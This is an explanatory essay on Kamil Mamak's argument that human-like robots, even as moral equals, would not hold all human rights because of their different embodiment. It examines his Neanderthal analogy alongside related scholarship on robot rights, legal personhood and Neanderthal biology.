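# Mamak's Neanderthal argument about robots and human rights

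## What does Mamak claim about robots and human rights?

In *Humans, Neanderthals, robots and rights*, Kamil Mamak (2022) argues that robots will never have all human rights, even if people come to accept them as the moral equals of humans. His reason is embodiment, which means having a particular kind of body, with its needs, limits and vulnerabilities. Humans make law for humans, so it would fit a being with a different make-up badly, however much that being's interests counted. Mamak gives the example of Neanderthals, the extinct close relatives of modern humans, who he thinks might have needed their own legal status.

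The article belongs to the debate about "robot rights", in which philosophers and lawyers ask whether machines could ever hold rights and, if so, which ones. It appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Ethics and Information Technology* (volume 24, issue 3, article 33) and is free to read. Mamak has doctorates in law and philosophy, and around the time of publication he held posts in criminal law at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and in the ethics of AI at the University of Helsinki, according to Behaviour in Crisis Lab's *Kamil Mamak*. Mamak (2017), in *Czy neandertalczyk byłby człowiekiem w rozumieniu prawa karnego?*, had already asked whether a Neanderthal brought back to life would count as a "human" under the Polish criminal code.

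### Moral status and legal status

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, so that others can wrong it, as they cannot wrong a stone. Philosophers often call such a being a "moral patient". De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) explain in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* that animals are the usual non-human example, because they can suffer and so people can wrong them.

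Legal status is the bundle of rights, protections, duties and liabilities that a legal system attaches to a kind of being, and it need not follow moral status. A company, for example, can own property, enter into contracts, and go to court in its own name if someone steals its money. Yet the theft harms only its owners, staff and customers, because the company itself cannot mind being poorer. The company has legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights or duties in law, but it cannot be wronged for its own sake. Lawyers often describe this personhood as a legal fiction, and De Graaf and colleagues add that the rights it brings protect the interests of human beings. Chief Justice Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) that a corporation is "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", with only the properties that its charter gives it.

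Mamak (2021) points out in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* that a farmer may lawfully slaughter the animals he breeds but can still be punished for cruelty to them. Many people would grant farm animals moral status, but in law they are property, "legal objects" rather than "legal subjects". Robots today are also legal objects.

Legislators can change who or what has legal rights. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes legal personhood as elastic, because lawmakers extend it when they find it useful, and says it has been elastic even among humans, since women long lacked political rights that men had. Ships have also had formal legal status. Mamak therefore answers yes to whether a robot *could* have rights, and regards whether it *should* as the hard question.

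People can support or oppose legal rights for robots without any view on whether robots can suffer. For example, in 2016 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" with specific rights and obligations. De Graaf and colleagues say the committee was worried about liability, because when a self-learning robot causes an accident, it may be hard to trace the decision back to anyone. A coalition of researchers, politicians and industry leaders rejected that reasoning in an open letter.

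Human rights are one part of a legal status, and an unusual one because people hold them simply as human beings, not because a charter or contract confers them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 lists them, and two binding treaties of 1966 set them out in detail, one for civil and political rights (a fair trial, free expression, the vote) and one for economic, social and cultural rights (work, food, health, education). When Mamak writes that robots will never have "all human rights", he is referring to this long and mixed list.

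### How much the thesis claims

Mamak is concerned with the content of human rights law. He asks what the rights protect, and whether a being with another kind of body has any of those things to protect. His thesis therefore goes beyond the point that, if human rights are simply the rights of human beings, robots cannot have them by definition.

The survey by De Graaf and colleagues gives an unintended illustration. They wanted to ask 439 people which rights robots should have, and they took most of their list from the human rights treaties. Much of it would not transfer as it stood. Robots do not eat, so the right to food became a right to access energy. Physical and mental health turned into updates and maintenance, and education into the development of new capabilities. The right to life sounded too biological, so they asked about a right to shape one's own biography. They also asked about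 a right not to be terminated "indefinitely", with that qualification because a robot that someone switches off can resume where it stopped. Other rights needed hardly any rewriting: voting, owning property, a fair trial. (The respondents were readier to grant energy and updates than votes and property, so the rights that carry over most easily on paper were not the ones that people most wanted to give.)

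This rewriting supports Mamak, but it also shows that "not all" is a modest claim, since a single human right that doesn't apply to robots would make it true. A defender of human rights for robots could reply that the right to food is a right to whatever keeps one functioning, so a robot with a claim to electricity has the same right in another form. Robots could share more of the rights if we describe them abstractly than if we stay close to the detail of actual law, with its rules on nutrition, sick leave or the age of majority. Mamak's case is strongest at that level of detail, which is the level at which criminal lawyers work.

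The support Mamak announces for his thesis is also somewhat weaker than the thesis itself. The thesis is about what should "never" happen, but the supporting claim is only that even fairly small differences in ontology, his word for what kind of thing an entity is and how it is made up, *could* create a need for new sets of rights. To get from this claim to the thesis, one has to add that every robot, however human-like, will differ from humans in at least one way that matters to at least one right. That is easy to believe about machines of metal and software. It would be less obvious for an artificial being grown from something close to human tissue, and much would then depend on what counts as a "robot".

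Mamak does not say that robots should have few or lesser rights, and he does not mean their separate status as a demotion. A year earlier, he had suggested that some human rights could extend to robots, others could not, and robots might have further rights of their own that arise from their distinct ontology. In his conclusion, he writes that counting human-like robots as humans in law would be anthropocentric and harmful to the robots themselves, since it could overlook aspects of their lives that are important to them.

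That worry is unusual in this debate, where the more familiar fear is about humans. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel describes critics who think that rights or personhood for AI would blur the line between humans and machines and so erode humans' standing. He considers this fear justified but thinks it can be calmed. Mamak, by contrast, arrives at a separate legal status out of concern for the robot.

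Mamak's earlier work on rescue cases helps show the gap he has in mind between moral and legal status. Under Article 162 of the Polish criminal code, anyone who fails to help a person in immediate danger of death or grievous injury faces up to three years in prison if they could have helped without serious danger to themselves or another person. Mamak gives the example of a bystander who sees someone on fire and must sacrifice an expensive coat to help, because nothing else is at hand. Present law would treat a robot like the coat, so anyone who knowingly hesitates to sacrifice a robot and lets a human die commits a crime, even if the robot is the moral equal of a human. Yet Mamak also allows that if robots were our equals, preferring humans could amount to discrimination based on what someone is made of.

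A legislature could fix that mismatch by ranking robots and humans alike, but this would not fix the mismatch in the 2022 article. Even a parliament that gave robots exactly the same concern as humans would have to write rules for beings that do not eat, may not age and can perhaps exist in several copies. Rules written for human bodies would serve these beings poorly, so on this view, equal concern is a reason to write different laws for them.

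### Between two camps

Mamak describes the question of robot rights as polarizing and places his thesis between two positions. Some would accept human rights for robots. *Are superintelligent robots entitled to human rights?* (2022) argues that if such robots had a higher moral and legal status than a typical adult human because of their greater psychological capacities, they should have human rights as well. Others think the question makes no sense. In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue that robots are not the kind of being to which anyone could grant or refuse rights.

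Like the first camp, Mamak is willing to treat a robot as a possible holder of rights, even as a moral equal. He disagrees with that camp about which rights would follow, because he thinks a moral equal need not have every human right. He shares the second camp's emphasis on the body. Birhane and van Dijk hold that to be human is to have a lived, embodied experience within social practices, and that artefacts are part of that life without being that kind of being themselves. They use embodiment to decide whether a thing can have rights, whereas Mamak uses it to decide which rights would suit a thing that can have them. A reader who agrees that embodiment matters must therefore still choose between these two conclusions.

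Companies show that rights without moral status are nothing strange, but this does not reassure the second camp. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane and two co-authors (2024) agree that corporate rights are the best legal analogy for robot rights. They treat the analogy as a warning because, in their view, corporate rights have mainly strengthened capital against workers, consumers and voters. Their objection is to rights that would serve a robot's owners. Mamak's thesis supposes a robot that matters for its own sake, and a company is not a good model for such a robot.

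### What Mamak grants and what he leaves unproved

Mamak argues that even if robots are morally equal to humans, they will not have all human rights. Moral equality is a large assumption, which he makes for the sake of argument. He does not try to prove that any robot is conscious, could feel pain, or has moral status now or will have it later.

He knows how hard such a proof would be. In the 2021 article Mamak went through four ways in which philosophers have tried to decide whether robots matter morally:

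- by their properties, such as sentience, intelligence or consciousness;
- by indirect duties, on the model of Kant's view that a man who has his old dog shot does the dog no wrong but damages his own humanity;
- by the relations that people form with robots;
- by environmental ethics, which already extends moral concern to trees and ecosystems.

The first is the most widely accepted, and he listed its problems: there is no agreement on which property matters, no settled account of what consciousness or intelligence is, and no sure way to tell whether a robot is in pain. He did not say which approach is right. The 2022 thesis does not need him to, because it assumes that the question has already been answered in the robot's favour.

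Many would answer differently. In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Müller finds that in real AI there is typically not even an individual that could have moral status, and sees no reason to think that robot rights are an issue now. If Müller is right, Mamak's claim has nothing to apply to yet, but it is not refuted. A convincing demonstration that some machine is conscious would not refute it either, since Mamak grants this from the start. An argument that moral equals must have the same legal rights could damage the claim, as could an argument that the differences between human and robot bodies do not matter to the rights in question.

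Mamak uses Neanderthals to support this second point. They were biologically very close to modern humans, and he argues that if even they would have needed a legal status of their own, then a machine, whose make-up is much less like ours, can hardly do without one. He does not argue that Neanderthals had moral status and that robots must therefore have it too.

The example suggests a separate inference about who can hold rights. If Neanderthals could have held rights, then rights need not be confined to one species. A robot would then not be excluded merely for being non-human, though it would still need whatever qualifies a being for rights.

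## How does the argument run from Neanderthals to robots?

Mamak first used the Neanderthal example in a four-page Polish article about criminal law. In February 2017 George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, announced that his team could "bring back" the woolly mammoth within two years by swapping mammoth DNA into the genome of an Asian elephant. The team had not produced a mammoth by 2019. Mamak reasoned that if this worked, scientists could, at least technically, do the same for a Neanderthal. He imagined a scientist who ignores the ethicists and grows one in an artificial womb, and he asked how the Polish criminal code would apply to it.

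### Three options for a revived Neanderthal

The homicide provision, Article 148 § 1, opens with the words "whoever kills a human". One Polish name for the Neanderthal, *człowiek neandertalski* ("Neanderthal human"), contains the same noun, which complicates the question of whether the provision covers Neanderthals. Mamak does not think the shared noun settles it. Legislators had in mind only *Homo sapiens* and had no need to specify this, because no other kind of human had existed for many thousands of years.

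Mamak then infers from the rest of the code what sort of human the lawmakers had in mind. This human reaches biological maturity at 17, the age of full criminal responsibility, and can recognise what an act means and control their conduct (the subject of Article 31). Some people claim that a Neanderthal raised in a modern family would behave like everybody else and even talk. If so, Mamak thinks, the code would apply to Neanderthals just as it does to us. But if Neanderthals as a group were less able to control their drives, for instance to respect other people's sexual freedom, they would not be "humans" under the current code.

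A court would then have to classify Neanderthals as something else, and the next category down is animals. In 2017 the maximum sentence for unlawfully killing a vertebrate was two years in prison, compared with life for killing a human. Mamak thinks animal status is inappropriate for a close relative who looks almost like us.

The court could instead interpret "human" to include the Neanderthal. Mamak sees no great difficulty in this where protection is concerned. Responsibility is harder, because Polish law punishes only the guilty, and people are guilty only if they understand that they are doing wrong. A Neanderthal with a different moral sense would be in much the same position as a person whom a court finds insane. An insane person who kills commits no crime, but anyone who kills that person faces the same sentence as for any other homicide, because the victim only has to be human. The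 law can therefore fully protect someone while holding them less responsible, or not responsible at all.

This is the most useful idea in the article, so it is a little puzzling that Mamak calls the solution incomplete, especially since Polish law applies exactly this combination to the insane. He does not say what is missing. Perhaps the problem is that insanity is an exception, which courts apply person by person against the standard of an ordinary adult. If every adult Neanderthal came under the exception, courts would have no standard for judging any of them. Mamak prefers a third option, new provisions for a being who is neither an animal nor quite one of us, and he thinks this is the most likely outcome.

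The text of the article does not mention robots, though its reading list includes a 2007 paper by Peter Asaro on robots and legal responsibility. Bodies matter little in the article, since nearly everything apart from the age of 17 depends on the Neanderthal's mind.

### From Neanderthal bodies to robot bodies

In the 2022 article the body comes first. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Law is a human product, and its makers have fitted it to human beings, who have bodies.
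2. Beings with a different make-up have different needs and capacities, so this law would suit them badly.
3. It would have suited even Neanderthals badly, although they were very close to us biologically.
4. Human-like robots differ from us more than Neanderthals did.
5. So moral equality would not give human-like robots the same legal status as humans, or all human rights.

Mamak uses the Neanderthals to "illustrate" his point, but the argument doesn't need them. If law fits human bodies and robots have different bodies, then law doesn't fit robots. The Neanderthal example addresses readers who agree that an industrial robot arm is nothing like a human but think a very human-like robot would be close enough for the law to fit. If Neanderthals, who were close biological relatives of humans, are not close enough, it is hard to see how a robot could be just because it looks and behaves like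 a human.

This reasoning from the nearer case to the farther one needs a single scale of nearness, and it is not obvious that one exists. A robot is much further from us in its materials than a Neanderthal was, but it might be nearer in its behaviour, since engineers could build it to speak our languages and follow our rules. A well-made robot might pass the test of 2017, the ability to grasp legal norms, where a Neanderthal failed. The philosopher John Danaher holds that a robot can have significant moral status if it performs roughly like beings that already have it, whatever is going on inside. Mamak called this view, "ethical behaviourism", the most practical response to our ignorance of what other entities are like inside. But he cannot let performance decide legal status as well, because a robot that behaved just like a human would then get human law. His thesis requires the body to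 affect legal status even when the behaviour is the same.

Laws written for humans could fit a robot badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a human-like robot works as a carer, that everyone accepts it as a moral equal, and that parliament passes a one-line act declaring it a human in law. The robot rents a flat and falls behind with the electricity bill. A supplier may disconnect most human customers after due notice because people can manage for a while without electricity, but for the robot this is closer to starvation. Then its manufacturer stops making a part for its power unit, and no law on health care obliges anyone to produce spare parts. The robot has a right to rest breaks and paid holidays, which it may enjoy but does not need in order to recover. If someone tears off its arm, the court treats this as maiming, though a new arm takes ten minutes to fit. If a technician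 edits its memory without permission, the court struggles to find an offence against the person that applies.

Mamak has this kind of harm in mind when he calls it anthropocentric to count robots as humans. The one-line act is generous, but because its drafters thought only about what matters to humans, it leaves out the protection the robot needs most while granting protection it hardly needs.

Still, the example does not quite prove that the robot needs a status of its own. Parliament could keep the one-line act and add a few amendments on power, spare parts and memory. The result could be called human status with amendments or a new status that borrows from human law, and the difference may be largely a matter of drafting. Mamak speaks of new sets of rights, a description that fits better as the list of amendments grows.

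### Can a Neanderthal be a human in law?

In 2017 Mamak wrote that the criminal code would not need to distinguish Neanderthals from us if they understood legal norms as well as we do. In the conclusion of the 2022 article, he drops that condition and writes that Neanderthals and human-like robots "cannot be counted as humans by law".

He may have changed his mind. But the two statements can also be reconciled, because the criminal code is a small part of the law, and the people it applies to need only be old enough, understand what they are doing and be able to control it. A Neanderthal could meet these conditions and still fit badly into other parts of the law. Human rights law, and the ordinary law that puts it into practice, deals with food, health, work, schooling and family, where the body is constantly relevant. On this reading, a Neanderthal could be a human under Article 148 but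 not under, say, the rules on testing medicines.

This works only if Neanderthal bodies, and not just Neanderthal minds, differed from ours in ways that matter to law. For example, if Neanderthals grew up faster or more slowly than we do, the age threshold of 17 would be wrong for them even if their adults understood the law perfectly. But legislators could set a different age for Neanderthals, and needing a different age is very different from not being human in law.

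Mamak is more careful in his abstract, where he says only that entities similar to us "might have required different legal statuses". The argument needs no more than that, but it does need some evidence. In 2017 he could leave open what Neanderthals were like and say what would follow either way, but his 2022 argument needs them to have been different from us, because otherwise they don't illustrate anything.

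### Which human rights would carry over?

"Not all human rights" means that robots could still have a great many of them. In 2021 Mamak put off deciding which rights carry over to robots.

Human rights can be roughly sorted by how much they depend on having a biological body. Freedom of conscience and expression depend on it very little, so a robot that was our moral equal would have as strong a claim to them as anyone. The ban on slavery would also apply, with large consequences, because robots today are property. The special protection of motherhood would have little relevance to a being that does not give birth.

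The right to life is harder to classify. Mamak asks whether a robot is "dead" if its body is gone but all of its data survive online. He adds that humans have struggled with this question too. People once counted as dead when their heart and lungs had stopped for good, whereas the later test is brain death. The right to vote is also a problem, because a robot could make ten thousand copies of itself the week before an election. "One person, one vote" works because each person has one body and cannot duplicate themselves at will. This example supports Mamak's argument better than food or rest does, because any drafter would notice that robots do not eat, while electoral law's assumption about bodies is so basic that nobody has had to write it down.

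The argument also depends on how one counts rights. In the 2021 paper, Mamak insists that robot rights are not an extension of human rights, and that a robot's "right to life" would merely resemble the human one. Taken strictly, this means a robot with rights to life, speech and a fair trial, worded exactly like the human ones, would still have no human rights. The thesis would change from "not all" human rights to "none", simply because the holder is not human. For the thesis to be about bodies, a right must count as the same right whenever it protects the same thing in the same way, whoever holds it. A robot could then have most of the rights in the thirty articles of the Universal Declaration and Mamak would still be correct.

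### Robots that do not end at their bodies

The robot discussed so far has one body with clear boundaries. Goding and Tranter (2023), in *The Robot and Human Futures*, argue that lawyers inherited this picture from science fiction. They trace it to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made robots exterminate humanity, and to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which built-in laws keep robots mostly obedient. The plots are very different, but in both, each robot lives in a single body, and humans and robots remain separate.

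Goding and Tranter find that legal scholars also tend to think of robots as having bodies. Ryan Calo, a leading writer on robot law, treats embodiment as an essential quality of robots. R. George Wright assumes "corporeal, embodied" robots even when discussing constitutional rights, where a body might seem irrelevant. Some scholars, however, explicitly include software.

Real machines have less clear boundaries, according to Goding and Tranter. An automated car or a robot vacuum cleaner has a physical shell, but it sends data to servers elsewhere, and the algorithms that run it use what the servers send back. The line between people and machines is also unclear. Drivers share the driving with their cars, and a delivery rider works as part of a combination of human, bicycle, phone and platform.

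The point about servers strengthens Mamak's case for new rules. If a robot's body is in a kitchen in Kraków and its memory is in a data centre in Finland, human law fits it even worse than it fits an android. But the point weakens his example, since self-contained human-like robots may turn out to be rare.

The mixing of humans and machines is more awkward for Mamak, because a separate legal status requires kinds of being that we can tell apart. In 2021 he recommended that humanoid robots carry a visible mark, such as a light or an object protruding from the head, and signal to self-driving cars that they are not human. But suppose that a person has a neural implant and keeps half of her memories on a company's servers. She is still human in law. If someone wipes the servers, the harm to her looks much more like the harm the technician does to the robot than like the loss of a hard disk.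 It might then be better to attach some of the new rights to needs, whoever has them, than to a kind of being.

### Software with no body at all

Mamak writes about human-like robots, and his reasoning extends only partly to a program with no body of its own. Rights to food, rest and bodily integrity would not apply to the program, so it would be even further than a robot from having all human rights. But his method of looking at a body and asking what it needs gives no answer for the program. One would have to start from other facts, such as that people can copy, alter, pause or delete it.

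*Incompatibilities between cognitive law and autonomous systems* makes a parallel argument based on minds rather than bodies. It argues that law is a product of human minds, so it is limited by human cognitive capacities, and that biases people cannot consciously detect influence their decisions when they make or apply it. Law might therefore be too anthropocentric for robots to apply effectively. This argument is closer to Mamak's 2017 worry than to the 2022 one, and it is probably the better argument for software. However, it mainly concerns whether machines could work with our rules, so it bears more on their duties than on their rights.

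A machine could have duties without rights, whereas the Neanderthal of 2017 might have had full protection and little responsibility. A program might follow rules reliably, and a legislature might find it useful to make it answerable for breaking them, even if it had nothing to protect. Criminal lawyers have begun to work on the question of responsibility. CORDIS's *Rethinking criminal law for a robotic future* describes ROBOCRIM, a project funded by the European Research Council that is to develop a new approach to criminal law and models for how institutions should respond to robot-related crimes.

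### The robot's shape and the people who see it

In Mamak's other writings, the robot's body matters mostly because of its effect on people. His 2021 paper starts from an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, who found that people who attribute feelings to a robot become less willing to sacrifice it to save a group of humans. Mamak also shows that a robot's looks can change what crime a person commits. Someone who attacks a robot believing it is human can be guilty of an attempted attack on a human.

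Mamak has continued this line of work since 2022. In a 2023 paper, he and a co-author argue that military robots should not look like humans because the resemblance may endanger human lives, according to the abstract on the philosophy directory PhilPeople. He has also looked for reasons to protect robots in criminal law beyond their being someone's property, and he finds them in how people experience machines that have bodies and act in social settings.

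In *Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs* (2025), Mamak argues that a human-shaped robot should have more protection than one with the same features but a different shape, because mistreating the human-shaped one could harm humans, indirectly and sometimes directly. Some scholars go further and treat appearance as relevant to moral status itself. De Graaf and colleagues report their argument that once robots look and behave just like us, the basis for a moral distinction may disappear. Mamak's argument doesn't depend on this claim because it rests on human interests, so it would apply even to a robot that felt nothing.

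This seems to conflict with the 2022 article, in which a human-like shape was no reason to give a robot human status, and doing so could harm the robot. In the later paper, a robot gets extra protection because of its human shape, and the protection is for the sake of humans. A humanoid and a robodog with the same software, battery and sensors would have nearly the same needs, so by the 2022 reasoning they should have nearly the same rights.

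Mamak can hold both views as long as the robots do not matter for their own sake. If they do, as the 2022 article supposes, the ranking by shape becomes hard to defend. A robodog that could suffer would have less protection than a humanoid that suffered no more, just because people do not see themselves in the robodog.

Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, had already made a similar complaint about philosophers who base robots' moral standing on how humans relate to them. He asks whether they have moved past human chauvinism or only disguised it, and concludes that their approach is "neo-anthropocentrism". The robodog paper is open about serving human interests, so it disguises nothing. But Mamak himself objected to anthropocentrism in 2022, and a rule that protects robots according to their resemblance to humans takes no account of what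 matters to the robot.

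## Would Neanderthals need a legal status of their own?

In the past thirty years, archaeologists and geneticists have learned much about how Neanderthals differed from modern humans, but they still disagree about the differences that matter most to Mamak's example.

The Neanderthals are named after the Neander Valley in Germany, where quarry workers found a partial skeleton in 1856. Nowell (2023), in *Rethinking Neandertals*, reports that they last shared an ancestor with us between 770,000 and 550,000 years ago. Our line evolved in Africa, while theirs emerged in Europe before 400,000 years ago and spread as far as southern Siberia. Neanderthals survived until about 52,000 years ago in the Levant and 40,000 years ago in western Europe. The two groups had children together in several phases between about 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, with mothers and fathers from both groups. Geneticists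 have found traces of Neanderthal DNA in every modern population they have studied. Some researchers think that interbreeding explains much of the extinction, because a larger population absorbed a small one.

### One species or two?

In 1864 William King named the species *Homo neanderthalensis*. Some researchers now prefer *Homo sapiens neanderthalensis*, which would make Neanderthals a subspecies of ours. Nowell thinks their interbreeding with modern humans doesn't settle the matter. On the usual definition, members of a species can have fertile offspring with one another but not with outsiders. Yet all species of the genus *Canis*, which includes wolves and coyotes, can interbreed and have fertile young, so the definition may be too crude for lineages that are still so closely related. In *When Neanderthals and Modern Humans Coexisted*, Zwart, Peeters and colleagues (2026) don't take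 sides and treat modern humans, Neanderthals and the Denisovans, another extinct group, as parts of one "metapopulation".

If Neanderthals belong to *Homo sapiens*, a declaration that gives rights to every member of the species covers them without further argument. But they are then not an example of rights-holders outside our species, which the separate inference from their rights to those of robots requires.

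Mamak's argument still holds if Neanderthals belong to *Homo sapiens*, because it depends on bodily differences and not on a species name. But it becomes more uncomfortable, because a special status for Neanderthals would then be a special status for one population of our own species, and states have a bad record with such statuses. Most nineteenth-century researchers regarded Neanderthals as an inferior race of *Homo sapiens*, and Nowell recounts how Europeans used the Neanderthals' extinction to justify imperialism.

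### Bodies, brains and speech

Nowell's review describes several physical differences that might matter to a legislator. The ribcages of four young Neanderthals, aged from newborn to about three, had grown faster than those of early modern humans, and milk teeth from Krapina in Croatia also suggest rapid growth in the first year. Other studies, however, put Neanderthal growth within the modern range, and weaning seems to have happened at roughly the same age as ours. Neanderthal girls probably began to menstruate earlier. Neanderthals' heavy frames and active lives may have required more food. Their blood-group genes would have made a pregnant woman's immune system more likely to attack her foetus's blood cells.

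Mamak cites two studies of the Neanderthal mind that point in different directions. In 2021 Conde-Valverde and colleagues used CT scans of fossil skulls to model how sound passed through the outer and middle ear. They found that Neanderthals heard well over about as wide a range of frequencies as we do, and a wider range than earlier hominins from Spain. They concluded that Neanderthal ears could support a system of vocal communication as efficient as modern speech. This matters because law is communicated mostly in words. Nowell finds more agreement about Neanderthal speech and hearing than about Neanderthal cognition in general, though some disagreement remains.

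The other study, by Pearce and colleagues in 2013, estimated how Neanderthals used their brains, which were about as big as ours. Because Neanderthals had larger eye sockets and heavier bodies, the researchers inferred that they used more of their brains for vision and bodily control, and less for social cognition, than modern humans do. If so, that would lend some support to Mamak's worry about norms. But the researchers had to infer brain regions from volumes, and then social skill from those regions, and either step could be wrong. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* (Peeters and Zwart, 2020) describes the evidence from this and similar brain studies as inconclusive.

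Later laboratory work has not settled the question either. One team put a Neanderthal variant of a single gene, NOVA1, into human stem cells and grew them into "mini brains". These were lumpier than mini brains with the modern variant, and their neurons fired sooner. Another team compared genes related to emotion, self-control and self-awareness, and concluded that modern humans have more than 200 regulatory genes, absent in chimpanzees and Neanderthals, that underlie self-awareness and prosocial behaviour. Of the findings in Nowell's review, this one is closest to the questions a criminal court would ask.

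The archaeological evidence is more flattering. Neanderthals buried some of their dead and hunted elephants. They made birch-tar glue in an underground space sealed against oxygen, a technique they are unlikely to have worked out in one attempt. At El Sidrón in Spain, an adolescent with a dental abscess had eaten plants containing a natural painkiller. Nowell thinks it is too soon to say whether researchers will ever agree on how Neanderthals thought.

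The more recent literature tends to treat Neanderthals as similar to modern humans. Zwart and Soressi (2025), in *Neanderthals and us*, argue that no rigid line separates the human from the not yet human, partly because Neanderthals had many of the traits that archaeologists once used to define "modern behaviour". They note that the archaeologist Ludovic Slimak disagrees and sees the differences in tools and traditions as signs of a different way of being in the world.

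### Could a Neanderthal follow a rule?

Mamak's 2017 question about criminal responsibility depended on whether a Neanderthal could understand that an act was wrong and hold back from it. Neither ability leaves much archaeological evidence. Zwart and Soressi reproduce Scerri and Will's list of what archaeologists infer from various finds. Seasonal camps suggest planning, collections of perforated shells suggest ornament, and burials suggest ways of coping with grief and perhaps shared values. "Shared values" is about as close as the list comes to norms, but it describes a group and doesn't show whether a particular Neanderthal could have held back when angry or tempted.

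Skulls are no better a guide to the mind. Hegel objected to phrenology in 1807 on the grounds that nobody can reduce a mind to skull bones, and Zwart and Soressi think this still holds, since people think with tools and language as well as inside their heads. Svante Pääbo, who led the work on the Neanderthal genome, conceded that we could not learn what the difference between Neanderthals and us was from even a complete catalogue of genetic differences alone. Peeters and Zwart quote him at length because he had set out to find that difference.

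When a court doubts whether a living defendant understood what he was doing, experts can examine him and talk to people who know him, but they can't do this for a Neanderthal. More fossils would help us learn how Neanderthals grew and what they ate, but probably not whether they could be guilty of a crime. So the evidence supports little more than Mamak's cautious "might have required", and it supports the bodily half of the case better than the mental half.

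### Riley's test, and whether to revive one

The direct way to find out would be to bring a Neanderthal to life. Riley (2017), in *CRISPR Creations and Human Rights*, considers such a being alongside a "humanzee", a hybrid of human and chimpanzee, and asks what either would need in order to have human rights. Riley's answer centres on the cognitive and moral abilities to benefit from a human polity and to contribute to it. A humanzee might have these abilities, Riley concludes, and possibly a Neanderthal too. (It is odd that the Neanderthal, much the closer relative, gets the extra "possibly".)

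On Riley's view, a Neanderthal who passed this test would have the same human rights as everyone else, whereas Mamak doubts that human law would suit even a moral equal. The two views could be combined by letting a being's claim to rights depend on its mind, and the particular rights it gets depend on its body. But Riley's view gives no reason to expect that Neanderthals would need a separate legal status.

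A familiar objection to Riley's test is that newborns contribute nothing to the polity, and some adults never will, yet all of them have human rights. Riley could reply that the test is only for beings in between animals and *Homo sapiens*, but then a Neanderthal would have to pass a test that no *Homo sapiens* has to take. *A hypothetical neurological association between dehumanization and human rights abuses* objects to such abstract tests because societies have used them to exclude people, as when men denied women equal rights for supposedly being irrational or emotional. It proposes to give human rights to the living human body after birth, whatever its mental qualities. Embodiment then brings a being under human rights law, which is the reverse of its role in Mamak's argument. The proposal would help a Neanderthal only if a Neanderthal body is a human body.

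Riley ultimately recommends not creating such beings, as the best way to respect their rights. Since a being that never exists has no rights to respect, the recommendation makes better sense as advice to a scientist who can foresee that the child's rights would be in doubt from birth.

Others have reached similar conclusions from practical details. Robison-Greene (2019), in *Questioning the Morality of Raising Neanderthal*, recalls that George Church, of the mammoth project, had spoken in 2013 of an "extremely adventurous female human" as a possible surrogate mother for a Neanderthal. Caplan (2025), in *Should scientists be allowed to bring distant human ancestors back to life?*, doubts that anyone could truly bring back an extinct species. Ancient DNA is badly fragmented, many edits at once may interact dangerously, and nobody can recreate the original womb, diet or upbringing. He argues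 that the "dire wolves" Colossal Biosciences announced in 2025 were hybrids, and that a Neanderthal would likewise be a partial reconstruction. Caplan wants an international body to debate and regulate any attempt, with protection for surrogates, penalties for unsanctioned work and strict liability for investors.

In 2026 an opinion piece in UnHerd objected that revived Neanderthals would form a "fuzzy third category", neither animal nor quite human, and would exist from the start to serve other people's purposes. Mamak thought in 2017 that a third category was the most likely legal solution, whereas the UnHerd piece treats it as a reason to ban the experiment.

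How scientists would make the child also affects Mamak's example. They would probably start from a human cell, edit its genes and place the embryo in a human womb. The blog post *Rosalind English asks* argues that a revived Neanderthal would have human rights for this reason, just as a genetically enhanced baby would. If that is right, any Neanderthal likely to come before a court would have an unusually good claim to ordinary human status.

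### Children, pregnancy and disability

Suppose a community of real Neanderthals lived among us, with the bodies that the fossils suggest. Human rights law already covers people who differ greatly. A newborn cannot speak or work, pregnancy brings needs that most people never have, and some adults cannot see, walk or manage money. Lawmakers have added specific rights for such differences while keeping the general ones. The Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) asks states to set a minimum age of criminal responsibility. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women requires special protection from harmful work during pregnancy. Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), refusing someone "reasonable accommodation", meaning adjustments that do not impose an undue burden, is discrimination.

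This method seems able to handle the known Neanderthal differences. Prisons and hospitals would serve larger meals. Doctors would use different growth charts, and clinics would screen pregnancies for blood-group conflict, as they already do for rhesus disease. A fairly short treaty would cover all of this, and every Neanderthal would also keep their rights under the Universal Declaration.

Another reason to prefer a shared status is that drafters forget things. If they forget something in a shared status, the Neanderthal misses a special protection but can still argue from the general right, whereas under a separate status the Neanderthal might not have the right at all. Mamak worries about the first kind of omission, but the second seems worse.

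His best reply is that these treaties deal with variation around a human norm. Childhood and pregnancy, for example, are temporary. A Neanderthal adult would be a healthy member of a population with different typical traits, and it would be strange, even insulting, for the law to treat each of them as a human with a medical condition. A healthy Neanderthal toddler measured against a human growth chart might seem to need a specialist.

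The reply has force, but it supports a second baseline for certain rules, not a separate legal status. Women are also a large population with typical needs of their own, and much law long took the male body as standard. Reformers corrected that standard rather than asking for a separate legal status for women, because women had already had one and it had meant fewer rights.

Interbreeding makes a separate status even harder to defend. Neanderthals and modern humans had children together for many thousands of years. If they did so again, a law with two statuses would need a rule for people with one parent of each kind, similar to the rules legislators have written to classify people by race.

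Mamak's reply would be much stronger if ordinary adult Neanderthals could not grasp legal norms at all. Voting, contracts and punishment would then need rethinking for the whole group. But bones, tools and genomes do not show whether Neanderthals could grasp such norms.

### One line or many

Peeters and Zwart would question the exercise itself. They ask why researchers keep looking for a line between "us" and Neanderthals when every proposed line, from language to ornaments, has proved open to dispute. They explain this search using the philosopher Val Plumwood's term "hyperseparation", the habit of turning differences of degree into differences of kind and ranking one's own side higher. They cite studies of diet as an example. Some researchers explained our survival by saying that modern humans ate more flexibly than Neanderthals. When new evidence suggested that Neanderthals had adjusted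 their diet to their surroundings while modern humans had kept theirs stable, the explanation changed to credit stability instead.

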